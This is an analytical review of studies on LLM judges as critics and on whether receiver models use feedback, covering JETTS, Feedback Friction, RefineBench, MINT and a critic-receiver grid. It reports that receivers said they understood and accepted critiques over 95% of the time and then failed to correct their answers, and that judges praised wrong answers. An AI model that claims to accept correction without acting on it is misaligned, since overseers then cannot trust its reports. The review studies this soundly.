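Zhou and colleagues looked at the candidates that each run produced to see why the gains were so small. Most runs contained few revisions. Llama 8B revised for considerably more rounds than the other three receivers. They think this may be because it takes up feedback more readily, because its first answers were worse, or both. Prometheus 2 7B prompted more revisions than the other judges, but this brought no meaningful benefit.

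The revisions also changed the results little. A candidate picked at random from a refinement run scored about the same as the greedy answer. On every dataset, a perfect selector scored lower when choosing among the refined candidates than among the resampled ones. In the extreme case, SFR-Judge 8B critiqued Qwen2.5 32B's answers to 1,324 MATH problems, of which 568 were wrong. None of the 568 was corrected, and no right answer became wrong.

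Llama 8B tended either to revise very little or to use all nine rounds. The judges still picked its first answer more often than any particular revision, presumably in part because a run with no revisions has only one candidate. When the judges chose a revision, it tended to be an early one, so the later rounds were mostly wasted. The final reranking added little, since scores were only slightly lower when Zhou and colleagues took the last revision instead.

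The early stops also make the comparison with reranking less equal than it looks. Reranking always had ten answers to choose from, while most refinement runs had far fewer and so used much less computation. The saving can be large because most of the judges rerank by comparing every pair of answers twice, once in each order. Ten answers need 90 comparisons, while a first answer and one revision need two. The effective ratio does not account for this saving, so it shows which method scores higher within a limit of ten answers but not which makes better use of each answer.

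### What the critiques contained

Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 critiques alongside the answers and found two main faults. Some critiques praised wrong answers for being clear. Others complained about minor style issues in correct answers, which led to pointless revisions and could make the answers wrong.

The JETTS paper illustrates the first fault with the problem of counting the squares, of any size, that contain the central cell of a five-by-five grid. Qwen2.5 72B counted four three-by-three squares instead of nine, so it answered 14 instead of 19. SFR-Judge 70B called the calculations "concise and easy to follow" and the count accurate, and the loop stopped there. Because the critique identified nothing to improve, the receiver had handled the feedback exactly as instructed.

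In the example of the second fault, Llama 8B correctly calculated a cosine of −24/25. The same judge confirmed the answer but said the solution had more steps than necessary. Llama 8B then kept revising its correct answer for several rounds, which was again more or less what the prompt required.

Both critiques begin by saying that the response "precisely executes the instruction", a phrase close to the wording of a sample judge prompt. The judges may have been working through a general checklist instead of checking the mathematics. If so, prompting the same models to find the first error and suggest a fix might have produced better critiques. But a new prompt may not be enough, because when Zhou and colleagues tried criteria specific to mathematics and code in the reranking task, the gap between subjects changed little.

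The reranking results give another reason to suspect the judges. When they scored answers one at a time, as they do in refinement, they were far too lenient. They often gave a 4 or 5 to a large share of the ten answers, and the most lenient judges consistently gave all ten the same high score. A judge this lenient will probably give a receiver few reasons to revise.

### Critic or receiver?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that judges' critiques are "currently ineffective" in guiding a receiver to better answers. That is a fair description of the combined system, but it attributes the failure to the critiques, which the scores alone can't establish. *RefineBench* makes the related point that earlier benchmarks, including RealCritic, mainly treat refinement as a proxy for the quality of critiques.

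JETTS did not include a critic known to be good. Every judge worked without the correct answer, and JETTS did not give the same receivers near-oracle feedback for comparison. In the earlier gain model, the share of sound critiques, q, was probably low. When q is low, we can learn little from the results about u, the share of errors that a receiver repairs after a sound critique, so these receivers might have used good critiques well or ignored them too.

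The low revision counts fit both explanations, because a receiver will stop early if the judge finds no fault or if the receiver ignores a fault that the judge found. The reading of the critiques suggests that the judges are the cause. This is the best evidence in the paper on this point, but it is limited. Zhou and colleagues describe the two faults in the critiques without saying how often each occurred, and they don't report how often a receiver failed to act on a sound critique.

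*ATLAS* (2026), a study of how to use extra computation at answer time, offers some outside support. One of its baselines is a version of Self-Refine, a revision loop, in which the critic alone decides when to stop. The critic accepted the first draft so often that most questions ended after one round of feedback. The receiver had no part in that decision, so its reluctance cannot explain the early stops. *ATLAS* also describes a variant in which the critic must reject the current draft until there are at least two revisions. Running JETTS that way would show whether more revisions would have helped, although Llama 8B's frequent nine-round runs give some reason to doubt that they would.

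JETTS also lacks a retry baseline. Reranking controls for the number of attempts, but the receiver samples each answer from scratch, and the judge's skill at choosing affects the result. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) compares revision with and without a critique, though only for models that critique themselves. Adding a self-critique stage to revision improved results in most settings, particularly for a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. Its score rose from 55.6% to 58.0% on MATH500 and from 0% to 6.67% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. The AIME gain amounts to only two of the 30 problems.

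### Newer judges

All the judges and receivers in JETTS's refinement task date from 2024 or earlier. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) reports JETTS results on choosing between answers for a newer judge, FARE-20B. FARE-20B was the only judge in that comparison to improve on greedy decoding for every receiver and benchmark tested. With FARE-20B as the judge, Llama 3.1 8B reached 49.85% on MATH, compared with 29.93% with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B. A smaller version, FARE-8B, struggled to help larger receivers on the harder benchmarks. These results suggest that newer judges are much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which a useful critic needs to do. They don't show that a receiver could use FARE-20B's critiques, because a judge can pick the right answer without explaining what is wrong with the others.

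*CompassJudger-2* (2025) provides more direct evidence by testing its judge's critiques on several receivers, using subjective tasks without a single correct answer. Every receiver improved after critiques from CompassJudger-2, while critiques from an older judge, RISE-Judge 7B, often made the revised answers worse. Since the receivers were the same, this suggests that the critic was the limiting factor with RISE-Judge. But the judge's developers ran this test themselves, and it compares revised answers with first answers. That corresponds to the ratio over greedy, which SFR-Judge 70B also raised above 1. Other developers have trained critics specifically to improve the receiver's revisions, as in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025).

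Giving the judge more information may help, as well as using a stronger judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) kept the task the same and varied only the material that the judge could see, on seven public benchmarks. When the judge couldn't see the material that the answers had to respect, its feedback left revised answers worse than the originals on instruction following and question answering. On instruction following, the loss grew with every round, and it persisted even when the judge could see the user's request but not the constraints on the answer. Across three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, what a judge could see mattered more than which judge it was. The authors work for a company, Hosho, and their experiments don't include JETTS. But the judges in JETTS saw only the question and the answer, with no worked solution or test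 results, so some of their critiques may have been poor for lack of information.

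## Experiments with near-perfect feedback

The judges in JETTS could not see a correct answer, so it is hard to say how much of their failure was due to poor critiques. One way to remove that doubt is to show the critic the answer. In the earlier gain model, this brings q, the share of sound critiques, close to 1. The gain is then about w·u, where w is the share of answers that are wrong at first and u is the share of those that the receiver repairs. Most of the remaining shortfall must therefore be due to the receiver.

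A receiver can fail to correct its answer in two ways. *Resistance* means that it could make the correction but doesn't, for instance when it repeats its old answer. *Inability* means that it tries to follow a sound critique but can't carry out a step that the critique leaves to it. Resistance calls for a receiver that acts on feedback more readily, while inability calls for a more skilled receiver or a more explicit critique.

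### Two precedents from 2023

Early experiments with improved feedback mostly showed that the critics were weak. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson et al., 2023) studied models that repair their own programs. When a program fails its tests, the model explains the bug and then uses the explanation to write a new version. Models using their own explanations often did little better than models that used the same amount of compute to write more programs. The experiments then kept the same model for the repairs but replaced its explanations. Explanations from a stronger model led to larger gains, and when human programmers explained GPT-4's bugs, its rate of successful repairs rose by more than half.

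Tyen and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them!*, gave the receiver much less information. They told it only where the first mistake in its reasoning was. Models were poor at finding the mistake themselves, but many answers improved when the model was given the location and redid its reasoning from that step. The method discarded any new version of the step that matched the old one, which ruled out the simplest form of resistance, repeating the original step.

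Both studies found that the critic limited the system's performance, but neither was designed to measure how well a receiver would perform with the best feedback available.

### How the Feedback Friction experiment works

Jiang and colleagues tried to measure that limit with nine tasks whose answers a program or another model can check.

| Task | What it tests | Does the critic see a worked solution? |
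|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | Yes |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, four options | Yes |
| MMLU | Many subjects, four options | No, only the answer |
| MMLU Pro | Harder questions, up to ten options | No, only the answer |
| TriviaQA and PopQA | Factual recall | No, only the answer |
| Five-digit multiplication | Ordinary arithmetic | Yes |
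| Hexadecimal multiplication | The same in base 16 | Yes |

The receivers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. When a receiver answered wrongly, it got feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds. Its prompt contained all of its previous answers and the feedback on each. Arranging the same history as a conversation made little difference.

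The feedback comes in three grades.

1. *Binary feedback* tells the receiver only that its answer was incorrect and asks it to answer again.
2. *Self-generated feedback* comes from the receiver model itself, which sees the correct answer while it writes the critique.
3. *Strong-model feedback* comes from GPT-4.1 mini, which sees the same material.

Binary feedback serves as a retry baseline, but on a multiple-choice question it gives the model a lot of information by ruling out every earlier answer.

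The critic is instructed not to reveal the answer or the content of the correct option, and a filter then masks any answer it reveals anyway. The filter removes every way of writing the correct letter on multiple-choice questions and all the listed aliases of the answer on trivia questions. The masking is looser for hexadecimal multiplication than for ordinary multiplication, because it hides only the final sum and leaves the partial products visible.

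Any leak that gets past the filter would help the receiver and make the measured shortfall too small. The filter could also make the shortfall too large, if it removes a number from a sound critique because that number happens to equal the answer.

### Target accuracy

Some errors will remain because the critique was poor, even though the critic had the answer. Jiang and colleagues account for this by comparing each receiver's score with a *target accuracy*, the score an ideal receiver would reach if it acted on all the feedback it got. Feedback friction is the gap between the two.

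They refer to their error analysis for the calculation, but that analysis gives no formula. The natural reading is that the target counts a problem as solvable unless the feedback or the question itself was at fault:

target accuracy = final accuracy + (1 − final accuracy) × share of remaining errors due to resistance

A hypothetical receiver that ends at 80% accuracy, with 70% of its remaining errors due to resistance, has a target of 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 94% and friction of 14 points. On this reading, the target depends on how someone classifies the remaining errors. If a stricter reader blamed the critic for more of them, the target and the friction would both fall, even though the receiver behaved the same way.

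The worked solutions matter too, because the critic relies on them. The paper's printed example, for 19,365 × 12,534, has four correct partial products but gives their total as 242,579,910 instead of 242,720,910. The error may be only in the printed example, since both Claude models scored nearly perfectly on ordinary multiplication.

### What the receivers achieved

With strong-model feedback, every receiver stayed below its target on every task. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Even the best models ended 15 to 25% below the target on AIME and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA. On hexadecimal multiplication, no model got more than 20% right.

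These percentages are based on few questions. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a shortfall of 15 to 25% is five to seven problems. The GPQA set has 198 questions, so 3 to 8% is 6 to 16 questions. The receivers also date from early 2025 or before, so the results are for models that have since been replaced.

The three Llama models gained much more from strong-model feedback than from binary feedback. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

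| Receiver | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +26.7 | +6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +33.3 | +13.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +26.7 | +10.6 |

Maverick solved 14 of the 30 AIME problems after being told only that its answers were wrong, and 22 with real critiques. This eight-problem difference is the paper's best evidence that receivers use critiques. With only 30 problems, though, the standard error of Maverick's final score alone is about 8 percentage points, or 2.4 problems.

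An analysis in the appendix shows even larger effects. Jiang and colleagues sampled 100 answers from Llama 3.3 to each question and grouped the questions by how often the model was right. On the 122 trivia questions it almost always got wrong, its first answer in the experiment was correct 4.1% of the time, and after feedback it had solved 75.4% of them. Nine independent retries at a 4.1% success rate would solve about 31%, so the hints must have supplied something the model couldn't easily produce on its own. Although the term "friction" emphasizes the remaining problems, the model made good use of most of the feedback on these questions.

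### Who is to blame for the remaining errors

To find out why some problems stayed unsolved, Jiang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini read the exchanges and classify each failure. They published the results for the two Claude models on four tasks. The table shows the percentage of failures that o4-mini attributed to resistance and to poor feedback. Other causes account for the rest.

| Task | Resistance, standard Claude 3.7 | Resistance, extended thinking | Poor feedback, standard Claude 3.7 | Poor feedback, extended thinking |
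|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 100.0 | 85.7 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| TriviaQA | 72.4 | 71.7 | 25.0 | 28.3 |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6 | 62.8 | 28.0 | 30.8 |

The labeller attributed between 62.8% and 100% of the failures to resistance. It attributed a larger share to the critic on TriviaQA and MMLU Pro, where the critic had no worked solution to consult. Feedback is probably less reliable without one, so this pattern suggests that the labels reflect real differences in feedback quality.

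Some of these percentages also come from very few questions. The GPQA figures for Claude 3.7 Thinking, 85.7% and 14.3%, match six out of seven and one out of seven.

Two people checked the labels on 50 randomly chosen errors per task and agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time, but with GPT-4.1 mini only 78% of the time. The high agreement with o4-mini is reassuring. However, the AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 50 AIME errors can't all be different problems that Claude left unsolved. The check must have included other models or repeated attempts at the same problem.

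A more serious difficulty is that the "resistance" label is ambiguous. It comes from one of six categories in the labelling prompt and covers any case in which the model "fails to incorporate feedback properly". That includes both a receiver that ignored a hint and one that tried to follow it and failed. The labeller, o4-mini, could record inability under a separate category for problems that are too complicated for the model, but that category is for problems that exceed the model's knowledge as a whole, and a model can fail on one step of a problem that is otherwise within its reach. The labeller also saw only the first five rounds, so it could not consider anything the receiver tried later.

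### Multiple-choice questions as a test of resistance

The multiple-choice tasks provide evidence of resistance without relying on a labeller. A receiver that rules out each rejected option on a four-option question must find the right one by its fourth attempt. This requires no knowledge of the subject, so failure after four attempts is unlikely to be due to inability.

With binary feedback, Maverick reached 85.9% on GPQA after up to ten rounds, leaving about 28 of the 198 questions unsolved. Jiang and colleagues report that models often kept returning to one or two options that earlier feedback had ruled out.

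For Llama 3.3, the appendix gives enough detail to compare the receiver with random guessing. The model answered 108 of the GPQA questions correctly at first and 180 after feedback, so it corrected 72 of its 90 errors, or 80%. Picking one of the four options at random on each of nine further attempts would correct about 92% of them. On MMLU Pro, Llama 3.3 corrected about 73% of its errors. Nine random guesses among ten options would correct about 61%, and nine guesses that never repeated a wrong answer would correct all of them.

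So on GPQA, the receiver did worse than if it had ignored both the question and the feedback. The setup may explain some of this. The standard prompt asks the receiver to answer the question again without telling it to avoid its earlier answers, and a model that reasons through the question afresh may reach the same conclusion. The Llama models also used greedy decoding (temperature 0), which presumably made repetition more common. Still, a model that has been told four times that B is wrong should stop answering B, and these models often kept repeating answers they had been told were wrong.

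### Two attempts at a remedy

Jiang and colleagues first tried to make the receivers' answers more varied by raising the temperature, starting at 0 and adding 0.15 in each round. The answers became more diverse but hardly more accurate, because the models now gave many different wrong answers.

The second remedy added rejection sampling. In each round, the receiver generates 25 answers, a filter removes any that have already failed, and the method picks one of the rest at random as the next attempt. If none remain, it picks at random from all 25. This produced clear gains over temperature alone for both Llama 4 models, on multiple-choice and other tasks, but both remained below the target.

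Rejection sampling rules out answers the receiver has already tried, so the next answer is new whenever at least one of the 25 samples contains an untried option. On a four-option question, three such rounds are enough to reach the right answer. A GPQA question can stay unsolved through many rounds only if all 25 samples keep repeating options already tried, even at a raised temperature and with several critiques in the prompt. A model that fails this way almost never produces the right answer, which is a more serious failure than choosing badly between two plausible ones.

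The same result means less on AIME, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and ruling out a few wrong ones barely narrows the search. A receiver that fails may simply be unable to do the mathematics.

### Hints that leave too much to do

Hints vary widely in how much they leave the model to work out. In the paper's simplest example, a model starts with 58 golf balls and computes how many remain after two losses. It gets 35 after the first loss, but then subtracts the 2 balls lost next from 58. The feedback is that it should subtract 2 from 35. A model that still gets the answer wrong has ignored the feedback.

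In a harder example, Llama 4 Scout had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. It treated the region around the centre as a smaller rectangle with sides half as long, and answered 1/4. The critique correctly explained that the boundaries are perpendicular bisectors of the lines from the centre to the corners, and that these are generally oblique. When asked, Scout wrote that it had updated its understanding. In its next attempt, it drew the bisectors, but described the region as a square and answered 1/4 again.

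Scout did act on the feedback, since it drew the lines that the critique had described, but it couldn't work out the shape they enclose. The missing step is short once seen. Each bisector passes through the middle of one quarter of the rectangle and cuts that quarter in half, so the answer is 1/2. The critique mentioned none of this. Jiang and colleagues present Scout as professing to accept the feedback and then not acting on it, but its second attempt looks more like inability than resistance, even though the final answer was the same.

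The results on the hexadecimal task support the same conclusion. With the partial products visible, the receiver mostly had to add a few numbers in base 16, yet all five models failed on more than 80% of the problems. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the critic was itself weak at hexadecimal arithmetic, which made some of its feedback poor, and they set a lower target for this task, which the receivers also missed. Models that reached near-perfect scores in ordinary multiplication probably failed here because they add badly in base 16, not because they began to resist feedback when the base changed.

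Jiang and colleagues also asked receivers whether they understood the feedback and had updated their beliefs. On all models and tasks, more than 95% of the replies to each question were yes, but the same models then failed to make the corrections. This is good evidence against relying on a model's own report of whether it has understood and accepted a criticism. It does little to show whether the models were unable to make the corrections or resisted making them, because a receiver could give the same reply in either case.

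### Does confidence explain resistance?

Jiang and colleagues tested whether models resist correction when they are confident. Their two measures of confidence gave different results.

The first measure uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words. If an answer consists of T tokens a₁ to a_T, and q is the question, then

confidence = exp[ (1/T) Σ log p(a_t | a₁ … a_{t−1}, q) ]

Confidence here is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It predicted well whether Llama 4 Scout's first answer was right, but not how much Scout improved after feedback. On GPQA the gains were largest at medium confidence, on TriviaQA they followed no clear pattern, and on MMLU and MMLU Pro they varied fairly little with confidence. The first version of the paper, released in June 2025, therefore ruled out overconfidence as a cause of friction.

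The second measure is *semantic entropy*, which ignores wording and looks at how much the final answers vary. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to the same input at temperature 0.7 and put those with the same final answer into one cluster. If P(C) is the probability of cluster C, then

H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

The entropy is 0 if all 50 responses give the same answer, about 0.33 if 45 agree and 5 give one alternative (counting each response equally), and 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers, so low entropy means high confidence. Confidence did matter this time, as normalised gain on mathematics, MMLU Pro and GPQA was close to zero at the lowest entropy and rose to between 0.4 and 0.8 at higher levels. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Jiang and colleagues conclude that confident predictions are hard to correct.

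The two findings are compatible. A model can phrase one answer in many ways, which lowers its token probabilities but not its confidence in the answer. It can also write several different answers fluently. Semantic entropy is probably the better measure of the model's confidence in an answer.

The two analyses also measure improvement differently. The token-probability analysis uses the raw gain in accuracy, which is necessarily small where most of the first answers were right. The entropy analysis divides the gain by the largest gain possible. Some of the disagreement may come from this difference, and using the normalised gain in both analyses would show how much.

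The entropy result is also hard to read as evidence about feedback, because a receiver whose answers vary will sometimes reach the right one just by retrying, whether or not it uses the critique, while a receiver that gives the same wrong answer 50 times out of 50 will not. Normalised gain would therefore rise with entropy even if the feedback were worthless. In the gain model, entropy raises r, the success rate of retries, as well as u. Repeating the analysis with binary feedback would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't do this.

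The way the responses were sampled adds to this worry. The paper defines the input for the 50 samples as the question, the previous answer and the feedback. If so, the metric measures how variable the receiver's next answer will be once it has read the critique. A receiver that repeats its wrong answer in every sample will obviously repeat it in the next attempt too. The metric therefore describes resistance accurately but does little to explain it.

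### Other causes tested

Jiang and colleagues looked for three more explanations and found little support for any of them.

On PopQA, improvement was not consistently related to how many Wikipedia page views the people and things in a question received. This result does not support the hypothesis that models resist correction about subjects that appeared often in their training data.

*Complexity.* Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplications than on five-digit ones, although it initially solved fewer of them (0.9% versus 2.2%). This counts against the hypothesis that longer calculations are harder to correct.

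The three Llama models rarely failed on the same questions, as they might have if some questions were unsolvable for every model (because of flaws, for example). Of the questions that at least one model left unsolved, all three failed on only two of 29 in GPQA and one of 141 in ordinary multiplication. The overlap was larger in AIME, at five of 14.

The low overlap is evidence that the receivers were mostly responsible for the failures, and it doesn't rely on o4-mini's labels. The three receivers shared the questions and the critic, so they should have failed together more often if most failures came from faulty questions or from subjects that the critic didn't understand. The AIME overlap is what one would expect if a few problems were too hard for all three.

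### RefineBench: telling the receiver what is missing

*RefineBench* reports much more favourable results for receivers. It contains 1,000 problems from 11 domains, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Its sources include the California bar examination, essay questions from South Korean universities, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. Each problem has a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, about ten on average. Where no official checklist existed, language models drafted one from the reference answer and the researchers revised it. Six experts with doctorates reviewed a sample of 854 criteria and judged 96.1% of them appropriate.

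A receiver answers the question, and GPT-4.1 marks the answer against the checklist. In *guided refinement*, the receiver then learns which criteria its answer failed and writes a new version. This continues for up to five turns, including the first answer. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion, so one with a 95% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria would pass only about 60% of the time.

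| Receiver | First answer | Second turn | Fifth turn | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 81.7 | 98.4 | 98% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.4 | 70.6 | 93.3 | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 76.4 | 94.7 | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 57.6 | 91.4 | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 64.8 | 79.0 | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 43.2 | 69.7 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.3 | 41.6 | 64.3 | 62% |
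| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.5 | 40.2 | 59.2 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 15.9 | 30.1 | 29% |

Resampling can't explain these gains, because the models hardly improved when they revised without feedback. That baseline isn't perfectly matched, though, since a model revising without feedback could stop early.

The headline finding is that proprietary models and open models of 70 billion parameters or more can reach near-perfect levels, but only 11 of the 34 models tested finished above 90%, and DeepSeek-R1 was the only open model among them. Models that answered well at first did not always revise well. GPT-5 gave the second-best first answers but finished well behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had started with a third of its score. The experiment limited reasoning models to 10,000 tokens, which may have hurt GPT-5, but o3-mini reached 98.2% under the same limit.

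Another test on the same benchmark gave the receivers only half of the checklist. They dealt accurately with the criteria they had seen but still struggled with the others. The hidden criteria act as a control within the same answer. The improvement on the visible criteria can't be due to extra computation or a lucky second draft, since either should have helped with the hidden ones too.

### Is a named omission easier to use than a hint?

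Both studies tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the two Llama 4 models. Claude met every criterion on 93.3% of *RefineBench* problems within five turns, but was still well short of its target on AIME after ten rounds. The tasks differ too much to compare these results directly, but the kind of feedback probably explains much of the difference.

A checklist criterion names something that a good answer contains. Suppose one criterion for a law question is "Does the answer consider whether the contract had to be in writing?" and an answer fails it. The criterion identifies the missing issue, so the receiver only has to write a paragraph about it. In the Feedback Friction experiment, by contrast, the critic has to guide the receiver towards a result without revealing it. The receiver must then work out that result alone, and it gets credit only when the final answer is right.

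*RefineBench* also uses the same checklist for feedback and for grading, so a receiver that does everything the feedback asks will pass. On AIME, by contrast, a receiver can follow every hint and still get the answer wrong by making an arithmetic mistake at the end.

Some criteria may give away the answer. The researchers derived most checklists from reference answers, and they describe no step that removes results from the criteria. Claude Opus 4.1 passed fewer than a fifth of all problems at the first attempt, but by the fifth turn it was failing only 16. Mathematics makes up 32% of the benchmark, or about 320 problems, so even if all 16 failures were in mathematics, the model had solved about 95% of those problems. This improvement is hard to explain unless the criteria contained a good part of the solutions.

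Telling a model which criteria it missed also appears to help. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro each finished roughly 20 points higher in guided refinement, which names the failed criteria, than when they saw the whole checklist without being told how they had scored on it.

A direct test would use the same problems and receivers and vary only how much of the correction the feedback supplies, from a bare hint to the corrected step. If receivers succeeded once the feedback spelled out the missing step, their earlier failures would look like inability. If they still gave the old answer, resistance would be the better description. On the present evidence, models often keep choosing rejected options in multiple-choice questions, but many of the failures that Jiang and colleagues count as resistance in mathematics could just as well be failures of skill.

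## Experiments that pair many receivers with many critics

Jiang and colleagues gave their receivers near-perfect feedback, but their main results come from a single critic, so they can't show whether another critic would have suited the same receivers better. Researchers can test this by pairing every receiver with every critic in a grid and measuring how much the results change with the receiver and with the critic. This design grew out of simpler experiments that compared revision with and without a critique.

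### Revision with and without a critique

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise one aspect of a passage, criticise the summary and revise it. In an example from their data, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game, and the revised summary put the kingdom in Minecraft. The researchers compared such revisions with direct ones, in which the model tried to improve its earlier summary without seeing a critique.

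Revisions based on a critique appeared better than direct revisions, made without one, only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Picking the best of eight new summaries took roughly the same computation and worked about as well. Picking the best of eight direct revisions may have worked better still. Small models hardly improved their summaries with either kind of revision. Because each model wrote its own summaries, critiques and revisions, these results can't show whether the small models failed as critics or as receivers.

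Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic ran a similar test in *Constitutional AI*. In the paper's method, a model answers a prompt designed to elicit something harmful, critiques its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. To check whether the critique was necessary, they had models skip it and rewrite directly. A separate model, trained on human judgements, scored the rewrites for harmlessness.

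Bai and colleagues found that critiques helped small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, but its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers. The revision request already included an instruction to remove anything harmful, unethical or illegal, and a large model probably needed no further guidance. They kept the critique step anyway because it may make the model's reasoning more transparent.

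### One critic for many receivers, and many critics for one receiver

*MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) separates the receiver from the critic. Its benchmark has 586 problems in reasoning, programming and a simulated household. A receiver has up to five turns, in which it can run Python code and propose up to two solutions. In the baseline condition, a simulated user checks the first solution and, if it is wrong, says only that. In the feedback condition, GPT-4 also comments on the receiver's work. The gain from feedback is the difference between the two success rates, so it excludes improvement from retrying alone.

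With GPT-4 as the critic, sixteen open models gained 1.7 to 17.2 percentage points, and four commercial models gained 6.5 to 15.2. GPT-4 lost 0.7 points when it received its own feedback. Wang and colleagues then kept GPT-3.5 as the receiver and tried seven critics.

| Critic | Change in GPT-3.5's success rate | Critic's own success rate, compared with GPT-3.5's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +15.2 | +33.3 |
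| Code Llama 34B, instruct | +3.2 | −19.1 |
| Code Llama 34B, base | +2.4 | −8.0 |
| Claude Instant 1 | +1.5 | +9.7 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | −0.5 | −9.7 |
| GPT-3.5 16k | −10.4 | +4.1 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | −14.0 | −18.3 |

The worst solver in the table was the second-best critic. A second copy of GPT-3.5 with a longer context window did serious harm as a critic, even though it solved slightly more problems than the receiver.

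The gains vary by 29 points across these critics, compared with about 16 points across the twenty receivers that GPT-4 helped. The choice of critic therefore mattered a lot for GPT-3.5. But the experiment varied the critic for only one receiver, GPT-3.5, and the receiver for only one critic, GPT-4. Llama 2's bad advice might not have hurt another receiver, and another critic might have produced larger differences between receivers.

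GPT-4's feedback was also a reasonable substitute for human feedback. Human judges rated 91.2% of it as at least as helpful as a person's, and GPT-3.5 succeeded about equally often after one turn of feedback from GPT-4 (33.6%) or from a person (32.7%).

### A full grid

Cupiał and colleagues filled in the whole grid. They took thirteen open-weight models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-OSS-120B, and used each as both receiver and critic. That makes 169 pairs, including thirteen in which a model critiques itself. Each pair worked on four sets of problems:

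- 512 olympiad mathematics problems from Omni-MATH
- 512 competitive programming problems from Codeforces
- 300 puzzles about the rules of unfamiliar languages, from BBEH Linguini
- 400 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1

The receiver has up to ten attempts, and a program checks each one. After a wrong answer, the critic writes feedback without seeing the correct answer or a worked solution. On Codeforces, it does see the test results, and on ARC, it sees a short diagnosis of how the grid is wrong. Both models see only the problem and the most recent exchange.

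The main measure is acc@K, the share of N problems that the receiver solves within K attempts:

acc@K = (number of problems solved by attempt K) / N

gain = acc@10 − acc@1

Averaged over the 169 pairs, accuracy on Omni-MATH rises from 23.8% (acc@1) to 52.1% (acc@10). This is a gain of 28.3 points out of a possible 76.2, or a normalised gain of 37%. On Linguini, average accuracy rises from 3.7% to 14.4%, a normalised gain of only 11%.

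Receivers make most of their gains early. The second attempt, which is the first with feedback, accounts for 30.5% to 58.1% of the total gain, depending on the task. By the fifth attempt, receivers have made 70.8% to 86.8% of the total gain.

### How much of the gain comes from retrying

The next table compares three conditions, averaged over the receivers. In the first, the receiver gets only an instruction to correct its answer. In the other two, it gets feedback, either from itself or from whichever critic raised its final score the most. The table gives the gain in percentage points, with acc@10 in brackets.

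| Task | Retry | Self-feedback | Best critic | Retry gain as a share of the best critic's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 (43.9) | 24.7 (48.6) | 36.9 (60.5) | 56% |
| Codeforces | 17.8 (52.8) | 23.8 (57.0) | 35.1 (68.7) | 51% |
| BBEH Linguini | 7.6 (12.0) | 9.1 (12.6) | 17.6 (21.6) | 43% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 11.6 (18.2) | 17.1 (26.9) | 23.1 (33.2) | 50% |

On Omni-MATH, receivers gain 36.9 points with their best critics. Retrying alone achieves more than half of that gain, so only about 16 points depend on feedback.

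Even 16 points is a generous estimate of what a critic adds, because Cupiał and colleagues picked each receiver's best critic after seeing the scores, and some of those critics probably scored well by luck. Averaged across critics, the gain on Omni-MATH is 28.3 points, only 7.6 more than from retrying. But that average includes some very weak critics, one of which has only a billion parameters.

Self-feedback had inconsistent effects. On Omni-MATH, six receivers had higher final scores with it than with plain retries, six had lower scores, and one had the same score. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 34.4% with plain retries to 62.9% with its own feedback, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 67.8% to 61.5%.

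The apparent benefit of self-feedback on ARC is doubtful. Gemma 4 31B solved 53.3% of the puzzles on its first attempt in the self-feedback runs but only 10.5% in the retry runs. Neither first attempt involved feedback, so something else must have differed between the runs. This receiver alone accounts for about half of self-feedback's average advantage in final accuracy.

Retrying matters less in a study of writing tasks, which have no single right answer. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained a critic for Qwen3-8B and had Qwen3-8B revise the same drafts under several conditions. The drafts averaged 72.33 points on WritingBench, a benchmark for such tasks. Revising without a critique added 0.97 points, and general advice to improve clarity and relevance added 1.01. The trained critic's critique of the draft added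 2.78, but its critique of a different draft added 0.55. The receiver was evidently using the critiques' specific comments on its drafts, though about a third of the improvement would have happened without them.

### The variance analysis

With a full grid, one can ask how much of the variation in gains goes with the receiver and how much with the critic. Take a made-up grid with two of each:

| | Critic X | Critic Y |
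|---|---|---|
| Receiver A | 10 | 14 |
| Receiver B | 40 | 44 |

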